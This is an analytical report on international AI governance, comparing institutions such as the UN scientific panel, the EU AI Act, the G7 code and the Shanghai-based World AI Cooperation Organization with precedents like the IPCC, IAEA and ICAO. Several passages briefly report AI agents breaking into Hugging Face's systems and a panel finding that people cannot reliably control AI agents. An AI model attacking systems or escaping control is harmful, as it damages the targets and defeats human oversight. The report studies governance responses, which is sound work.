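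In October 2023, at the end of their Hiroshima process, the G7 governments published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They said the principles built on those the OECD had adopted in 2019. The OECD then designed a questionnaire about how companies manage risk, and about 20 organisations answered it in the first round, in 2025. The OECD's best-known method is peer review, in which governments examine each other's policies, but nobody checks the companies' answers in this way.

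### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China instead founded a new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Besides China, the founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

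The signatories committed to the purposes of the UN Charter, but the organisation is outside the UN system. Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No older institution is named as a model in these accounts, so there is no evidence that it followed any precedent other than the usual form of a treaty organisation.

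The closest precedent for the Shanghai organisation may be the IAEA's work helping countries use nuclear technology. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. But the IAEA's help comes with safeguards, and the Shanghai agreement, as reported, includes no comparable checks. Without them, the organisation is easier to join but does little to control dangerous AI.

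### Results

The table lists the strongest evidence for each institution. The grade for the Safety Report is the most open to dispute, because many scientific academies also review research without recommending policies. The deciding evidence is that Sunak named the IPCC when he proposed the report and that countries nominated its advisers.

| Institution | Precedent claimed | Features copied | Features dropped | Grade of evidence |
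|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Vaccine Taskforce | Outside leader with direct access to the prime minister; rapid hiring | Buying products | Named, for the taskforce it grew from |
| Other national institutes | UK AI Safety Institute | Government testing of advanced models | Usually, a team built from scratch | Copied, mostly by extending existing agencies |
| International AI Safety Report | IPCC | Review of research without recommendations; advisers nominated by countries | Government approval; long cycle | Copied, but only weakly |
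| UN scientific panel | IPCC; UN radiation committee | "Non-prescriptive" mandate; link to a political forum | Government approval; control by member states | Named, in the report that proposed it |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN climate conferences | Presentation of the scientists' findings | Treaty; negotiated decisions | Named, in the same report |
| EU AI Act | EU product-safety law | Standards; conformity assessment; CE mark | All but a form of standards, for general-purpose models | Named, and an extension |
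| EU AI Office | None | None | None | Extension only |
| Council of Europe convention | European Convention on Human Rights | Existing rights and duties | Court | Named, and an extension |
| G7 Hiroshima code | OECD AI Principles | Voluntary principles; OECD support | Peer review | Named, and an extension |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | None | None | No evidence of a precedent |

The rival explanation fits the evidence well. Officials in the EU, the Council of Europe and the G7 followed precedents that they or their close partners already administered. Of the famous precedents, only the IPCC and the climate conferences had much influence on new institutions. CERN, aircraft certification and drug approval had little or none, at least on the bodies in the table.

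### No inspectors

None of these institutions received inspection powers like the IAEA's, although the idea had prominent support. OpenAI's leaders proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023, and Guterres backed the idea soon after, according to the Carnegie Endowment. He then asked his advisory body to consider whether the world needed a new agency.

The IAEA was the most frequently cited precedent of 2023, but it influenced only speeches and studies, not any institution. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI discussed it at some length and decided against recommending an equivalent for AI. The body concluded that the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also pointed out that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while weapons based on AI may be neither.

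In 2024 the advisory body listed developments that might justify a stronger body, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that stopping the OpenAI incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents. A day later, 21 countries asked the UN to consider a new body that would verify compliance. The advisory body had therefore roughly anticipated what would prompt such a request, though it could not make governments act.

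The EU's AI Office comes closest to having inspectors. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models through an interface or by examining source code, and appoint outside experts. But these powers cover only companies that offer models in the EU. They were not designed to find a secret training project in another country, which is what people usually have in mind when they call for an IAEA for AI.

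Governments can also get access by asking for it. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess the model. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A request like this can work quickly, but its success depends on who is in office and how much the company fears the consequences of refusing.

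### Did the borrowed designs help?

The IPCC model was most useful where institutions adapted it. Unlike the IPCC, the UN panel doesn't need governments to approve its conclusions, so it could publish a brief on a recent incident. But governments may find it easier to dismiss conclusions they never approved. The United States objected to the panel from the start, and an American official said that it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" under authoritarian influence, according to the Inquirer. Government approval doesn't guarantee lasting support either. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, although American delegates had helped to approve its summaries for decades.

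A harder weakness to fix in the model is that the General Assembly gave its panel no right to see companies' records, which hold much of the evidence about frontier AI. In the LawAI review, Maas and Villalobos also cite Roberts, who notes that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC. AI scientists, by contrast, have had to build a consensus and a panel at the same time.

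Product-safety law gave the EU's AI Act a tested legal structure, a network of assessors and a strong incentive to comply, since companies need the CE mark to sell high-risk systems. But it also made the timetable depend on standards bodies. A test for whether a person can properly oversee hiring software is much harder to write than one for whether part of a toy fits into a cylinder. The high-risk rules were delayed largely because the Act borrowed its design from product-safety law.

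Existing principles helped the G7 and the Council of Europe agree quickly, but the texts they adopted are weakest on enforcement. The G7 left compliance to the companies, and the Council of Europe left much of it to each government.

The Vaccine Taskforce was a good model for starting quickly. Britain had a capable team of AI testers within months, and other countries followed. But the taskforce was a poor guide to dealing with reluctant companies, because vaccine makers wanted Britain's orders and so had reason to cooperate. AI developers gain less from being tested and can stop cooperating, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 out of the British institute's pre-release tests.

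## Combining precedents in one institutional design

The AI institutions of 2023 to 2025 came about one at a time, with no plan for how they would work together. A government that wanted to plan the whole arrangement could use the head-to-head comparisons to decide which part of each precedent to keep.

### Assigning precedents to functions

The designer first lists the jobs that need doing, then picks for each one the precedent whose enabling conditions AI comes closest to meeting. That may not be the precedent with the best record. Nuclear safeguards have a better record than DNA screening, but they depend on a scarce material that inspectors can count. A company that sells access to an AI model has no such material, but it can check its customers, as DNA suppliers do.

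The next step is to write down what has to change in each precedent. Proposals tend to skip this step, although a change can remove the feature that made the precedent effective. For instance, a bank examiner who needed the bank's permission to enter would have little authority.

| Function | Precedent | Condition that AI meets | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | IPCC | Governments disagree about a large body of evidence | Reports within months; a legal right to companies' records |
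| Controlling release | Phased drug trials | Developers control access to closed models | Wider access in stages, instead of approval for each use |
| Supervising developers | Bank examiners | A few large companies hold the records | Entry by law, not by invitation |
| Screening customers | DNA suppliers | The seller sees each request | Coverage of the whole industry |
| Setting common standards | ICAO | The product crosses borders | Faster revision; a role for companies and outside experts |
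| Checking limits on training | IAEA safeguards | The largest training runs need scarce chips | Inspectors count chips and running time, and look for undeclared sites from the start |
| Sharing research equipment | CERN | Universities can't afford it alone | Regular replacement of chips |
| Containing a dangerous open-weight model | None | None | Not applicable |

A precedent can depend on an easily overlooked condition, such as a government's ability to block access. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick's paper for the Carnegie Endowment explains that ICAO has no police force, but its members are supposed to keep airlines that break the rules out of their airspace. A government could similarly bar the developer of a closed model from selling access in the country, but it couldn't use this method to block a model that people have already downloaded.

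That is also why the last row is empty. Public health comes closest to filling it, since vaccination protects people from a virus that nobody can recall. Fixing software flaws does something similar, but it reduces the damage without containing the model. The designer should leave the cell empty, spend more on defences and be stricter about release, because entering a famous precedent there would only hide the problem.

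### Conflicts between borrowed parts

Precedents that work well separately can conflict when combined. Some of the older institutions had such conflicts within them and changed only after a scandal or an accident.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, until Congress decided in 1974 to give the licensing to a separate regulator. The FAA had a legal duty to promote air travel until 1996, when Congress removed it after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. The IAEA still both promotes nuclear technology and polices it. Separating the two jobs completely would be risky, though, because access to the technology was part of what persuaded many states to accept inspections. An AI agreement could have one body provide access to advanced models and another judge whether countries had broken the agreed limits. A country that broke them would lose its access.

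Openness can conflict with security even when everyone wants more information. When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full agent traces, which record each step an AI agent took, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Delangue's company in July, and traces would help others defend themselves. But the trace of a successful break-in can also show attackers how to carry out another.

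Aviation has a partial solution. Klein and Patrick note that ICAO publishes the results of its safety audits but shares security audits only among governments. An AI body could similarly publish the causes of an incident and send the working attack only to people who have to fix the flaw. Safety and security information are harder to separate in AI, because one test result can be both a safety finding and a security secret.

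Scientific panels and emergency bodies work at different speeds. Klein and Patrick suggest dividing AI assessment among specialised panels, as under the ozone treaty, and monitoring for new dangers, as the Financial Stability Board does for the financial system. They also propose that the scientific body keep a register of advances in civilian AI, so that governments don't have to wait for its next report. One precedent is the Biosafety Clearing-House, through which countries share information about genetically modified organisms.

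Even a fast panel holds up action if governments may act only on its findings, since anyone who wants delay can ask it for more study. Governments could instead restrict a model on provisional evidence for a fixed period, perhaps six months, after which the restriction would lapse unless the panel supported it. That would give the scientists time to disagree without leaving a dangerous model on the market.

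Copying the same national regulator in many countries creates a different problem. If 20 governments each created an FDA for AI, a developer might have to pass 20 sets of tests, and countries without testers would gain nothing. Under the Chicago Convention, states accept each other's airworthiness certificates issued under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards. American and European drug regulators approve medicines separately but rely on each other's factory inspections.

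In a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica's delegate proposes starting with "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Global Dialogue, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes, compatible incident reports and test methods that work in several languages. They would then work towards recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates. This order is sensible because a government can't judge a foreign certificate until it knows what its terms mean.

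Recognizing other countries' tests also exposes every country to the mistakes of the weakest tester. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, and the European regulator did its own review of the design before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI agreement would need to give countries a similar right to quickly stop relying on another country's tests.

### A central body or a regime complex

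Klein and Patrick expect AI governance to become a regime complex, and they see advantages in this. Different institutions can work on different problems at the same time, each with the members it needs. A few countries with good testers can agree on testing methods while the UN helps poorer countries use AI, and neither has to wait for a treaty.

With nobody in charge, institutions duplicate each other's work and leave gaps, and it's hard to hold any of them responsible. A government that dislikes one body can turn to another or found its own, which is called forum shopping. Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as a warning of how badly discord among major powers can fragment a field.

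Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined the same choice in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of other international regimes. They found that a central body has more political power, is more efficient, and is easier for small countries to take part in, since they can't send experts to a dozen separate forums. But it may also be slow and brittle, and may have to choose between strict rules and a large membership.

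They were less sure about forum shopping, which can help as well as harm. In the 1980s, rich countries moved much of the negotiation over intellectual property from a specialised UN agency to world trade talks, where they had more leverage. Those countries got stricter rules with real penalties, and many poorer countries resented it. Whether the move was an abuse or a way around a blocked institution depends largely on one's view of the rules.

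Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for a while and advised monitoring whether the separate institutions were organising themselves. Six years later there are more institutions, including a rival centre in Shanghai, and little sign that they have agreed on how to divide the work.

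The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest, because the choice of whether to centralise can differ by function. Incident reporting benefits most from a central body, since reports that use different definitions can't be added up. Rules for medical AI belong with people who understand medicine. Klein and Patrick favour teaching existing agencies about AI for this reason, and note that the World Health Organization (WHO) had already begun writing standards for AI in health.

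A small central body therefore looks like the safer choice. It could keep one definition of a serious incident, run one register and have the power to call a meeting. Governments could give it more to do if it worked, and they would not have relied on it for everything if it failed.

### The danger of picking convenient precedents

People can also combine precedents cynically, choosing only the parts that serve their interests. A developer could cite the internet to argue against approval before release, bank supervision to argue for confidential findings, and CERN to argue for public money. A campaigner for strict rules could borrow the burden of proof from drug approval and the inspectors from the IAEA, but leave out the appeals and limits that come with them. A leading AI power might emphasise the part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that restrains other countries and say less about the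 nuclear powers' promise to disarm.

Agreeing on the functions and criteria beforehand makes it harder to borrow a precedent's name without its obligations. Once everyone has agreed that a precedent for outside assessment must give assessors a right of entry, a company can't cite bank examination while admitting only the assessors it invites. It also helps to record what each borrowed part requires in return. Drug makers accept trials and get a market that untested competitors can't enter, so an AI developer that wants a protected market should have to accept trials too.

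This doesn't remove the problem, because parties will argue about the criteria instead, and experienced negotiators can often guess which precedent a criterion favours. Adding a few reasonable rows to the feature matrix changed the winner. But the parties would at least be arguing publicly about what matters. People with opposing interests could draw up the list of criteria together and publish it before scoring the candidates.

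### The September 2026 statement, part by part

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* is a useful test of combining precedents because it calls for several functions at once and names no older institution as a model. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026), current as of 21 September, lists signatories from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc reported 21 countries when the Dutch government released it the next day. Others can still sign.

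The text contains three requests. Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

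Some of the statement is less specific than it sounds. The request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, which can't impose requirements on their competitors. "Enable verification" could mean inspecting data centres or merely publishing test methods. The statement sets no thresholds and doesn't mention open-weight models, the one case that no precedent fits.

The table matches six parts of the statement to precedents. The last column shows how much the signatories could achieve without the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India.

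| Part | Precedent | Main change | Feasible without the six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Phased drug trials | Staged access, with more evidence before open release | Partly, for models sold in the signatories' markets |
| Outside assessment | Bank examiners | A legal right of entry | Partly, but most leading developers are in the United States and China |
| Incident sharing | Convention on nuclear accidents; NASA's confidential reports | A common definition; duties for companies | Yes, with large gaps |
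| Standard setting | ICAO | Frequent revision; a role for outsiders | Yes, at first |
| Compliance checks | ICAO audits, then IAEA safeguards | Tracking of chips and their use | Only among themselves |
| Meetings at thresholds | WHO emergency committees | Agreed measures of capability | Hardly |

Testing and outside assessment can't depend on companies' goodwill. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. But both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for pacing frontier AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases may have been safe, but outsiders had no legal power to check the models beforehand.

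For serious incidents, the best precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It requires a state to promptly warn others about an accident whose radiation could harm them. Such accidents are difficult to conceal because other countries can measure the fallout. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. But a company may not notice that a foreign AI agent has broken into its systems, so the agent's developer has to report it. Near misses are better suited to confidential reports like those NASA collects.

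Speakers at the Security Council broadly agreed on this function. According to Xinhua, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman wanted rapid reporting and classification, and secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators about vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security. The G7 had discussed incident sharing earlier in the year, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Four of the six absent countries belong to the G7, so they might accept this function sooner than the others.

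ICAO is the best model for common standards, but its members are governments, while private companies lead AI development. Klein and Patrick suggest the International Labour Organization as a guide to wider participation. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the organization's annual conference. An AI body could give seats to developers and independent experts. It would also need a rule that no group of companies can block a standard, or developers would soon be regulating themselves.

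The signatories could begin checking compliance with ICAO-style audits of whether each government enforces the agreed rules. These audits need no new technology. Meanwhile, the signatories could prepare for IAEA-style inspections of data centres.

Inspections would need to cover how people use models as well as how developers train them. Ansari finds that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a revoked American executive order do not cover computing power used after training. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of the twenty methods the paper rates for monitoring or controlling models in use, but none is adequate against a state with strong technical skills that runs the model itself. These checks could therefore help enforce rules on companies well before they could help enforce a treaty on a major power.

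Meetings at capability thresholds have the weakest precedent. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The WHO's director-general can then convene experts and declare an emergency without the state's consent. The experts were divided when they first met over Covid-19 in January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later. Many governments then ignored the WHO's advice, for example on travel.

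Doctors can count infections, but a model may cross a threshold in a test that only its developer sees. The design would therefore have to require the developer and any outside evaluators to report the result. Governments would also have to agree beforehand on what a meeting could decide, such as a delay in release or tighter security for the model's weights, or the meeting would produce only expressions of concern.

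### Weighing the absent countries

None of the five countries with a veto in the Security Council, including Russia, had signed by 22 September. This matters most for compliance, because the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons depend on the Council when a state refuses to obey. A new body could report violations but would have no powerful enforcer.

The absence of the United States and China matters most, because they have most of the leading developers and computing power. President Trump told the UN on 22 September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, ABC News reported. Without China, the signatories can't promise American developers that their main rivals would follow the same rules, which gives Washington another reason to refuse.

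Britain seems to prefer a different venue. According to Stanciuc, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain agreed in November to work more closely on AI security and international governance with Norway, a leading signatory. The signatories would gain a lot from Britain's experienced testers, and these moves suggest Britain could help them without signing.

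France's absence made a headline in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but it may matter less legally, because the EU's AI Act applies in France anyway. Japan makes machines and materials that chip factories need, so a scheme to track chips would be weaker without it. India's absence is more a problem of legitimacy, because India is the world's most populous country and many of its people use AI developed elsewhere.

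On 9 November President Macron hosted talks in Paris that filled some of these gaps. France signed the resulting Paris Call with Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, all five of which had signed in September. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks, but the US didn't sign either.

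In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for non-sensitive test methods and results, and accepted independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. These commitments cover testing, outside assessment and standards, but the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

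Verification is again the function that governments find hardest to accept. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the subjects that urgently need results. The Canadian version of the same sentence leaves it out, though this may be only an editing slip.

The signatories could still make membership attractive by recognising each other's tests. A developer that passed in Singapore or Canada could then enter all their markets, including the EU's, while other developers faced separate checks. The Montreal Protocol similarly used trade to make staying out expensive. This pressure would work on companies that sell models abroad, but not on secret military projects or developers that give their weights away.

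### Testing a design against several futures

A design also has to keep working through developments that nobody can predict. Frontier models might stay closed and expensive, cheap open-weight models might catch up with them, or users might add most of a model's dangerous abilities after release by giving it tools and more computing power. One cautious rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result across these futures is least bad.

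The scores below are invented to show the method. A score of 0 means the option prevents no serious harm, and 10 means it prevents all of it. Each option costs the same.

| Option | Closed and costly models | Cheap open models | Abilities added by users | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors for chips and data centres | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Supervision of developers | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Stronger defences, such as software fixes and DNA screening | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
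| Half supervision, half defences | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The inspectors get both the highest and the lowest score in the table because their work depends on chips being scarce. The mixed option at best ties for the top score, but maximin selects it because its worst score, 5, is higher than any other option's worst score. It scores slightly above the average of its two halves because the first money spent on each usually does the most good.

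Someone who trusts forecasts could weigh the futures by probability instead. Let *p* be the probability that frontier models stay closed and costly, and suppose that the other two futures are equally likely. The expected scores for inspectors and for the mixed option are then:

inspectors = 9*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) = 2.5 + 6.5*p*

mixed option = 6*p* + 5.5(1 − *p*) = 5.5 + 0.5*p*

The two options have the same expected score when *p* is 50%. Inspectors have the higher expected score when *p* is above 50%, and the mixed option does when *p* is below it. So a disagreement about inspectors may be a disagreement about whether open models will catch up.

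Maximin avoids the need for a forecast, but it gives an unlikely future as much influence as a likely one, so a single far-fetched scenario can decide the result. Analysts should therefore include only futures supported by some evidence. All three futures considered here meet this standard, since leading developers still keep their best models closed, open models follow within months, and extra computing already makes released models more capable.

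The scores need the same check as the matrix. Here the mixed option would stay ahead as long as all its scores stayed above 3, so small disagreements about them don't change the result. If small disagreements could change it, the table would not justify choosing the leading option over the runner-up.

### Triggers for a new comparison

The futures in the table will not stay equally plausible, so the designers should decide in advance what would trigger a new comparison. Each trigger has to be something outsiders can observe. "AI becomes more dangerous" would not work, because the parties will disagree about whether it has happened. The trigger levels below are suggestions.

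| What to watch | Level that triggers a review | Part of the design to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between closed and open-weight models on private tests | Under 4 months or over 18, twice in a row | Balance between supervision and defences |
| Where developers train frontier models | One appears from a site that nobody had declared or detected | Safeguards on chips |
| Abilities added after release | A model below the training threshold passes a test for dangerous abilities | Thresholds based on training |
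| Verification equipment | It withstands hostile testers in a pilot project | Whether to begin inspections |
| Incident register | The press reports a serious incident before the register does | Reporting duties |
| Membership | The United States or China joins, or a major member leaves | Division of work between the central body and coalitions |

Some triggers would justify stricter rules and others looser ones. If the gap between closed and open-weight models grew to two years, for example, inspections would be more useful and governments could spend less on emergency defences. Companies and countries that have yet to join would see a list that can only tighten the rules as a trap.

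A fixed review date is useful in case nobody wants to admit that a trigger has been met. September 2027, when the UN reviews its AI panel and Global Dialogue, would be a convenient first date, with annual reviews after that. Someone who doesn't run the institution, perhaps the scientific panel or any five member governments, should have the right to call an earlier review. The reviewers should start from the original functions and criteria and explain any changes they make, so that nobody can change these just to favor a different precedent.
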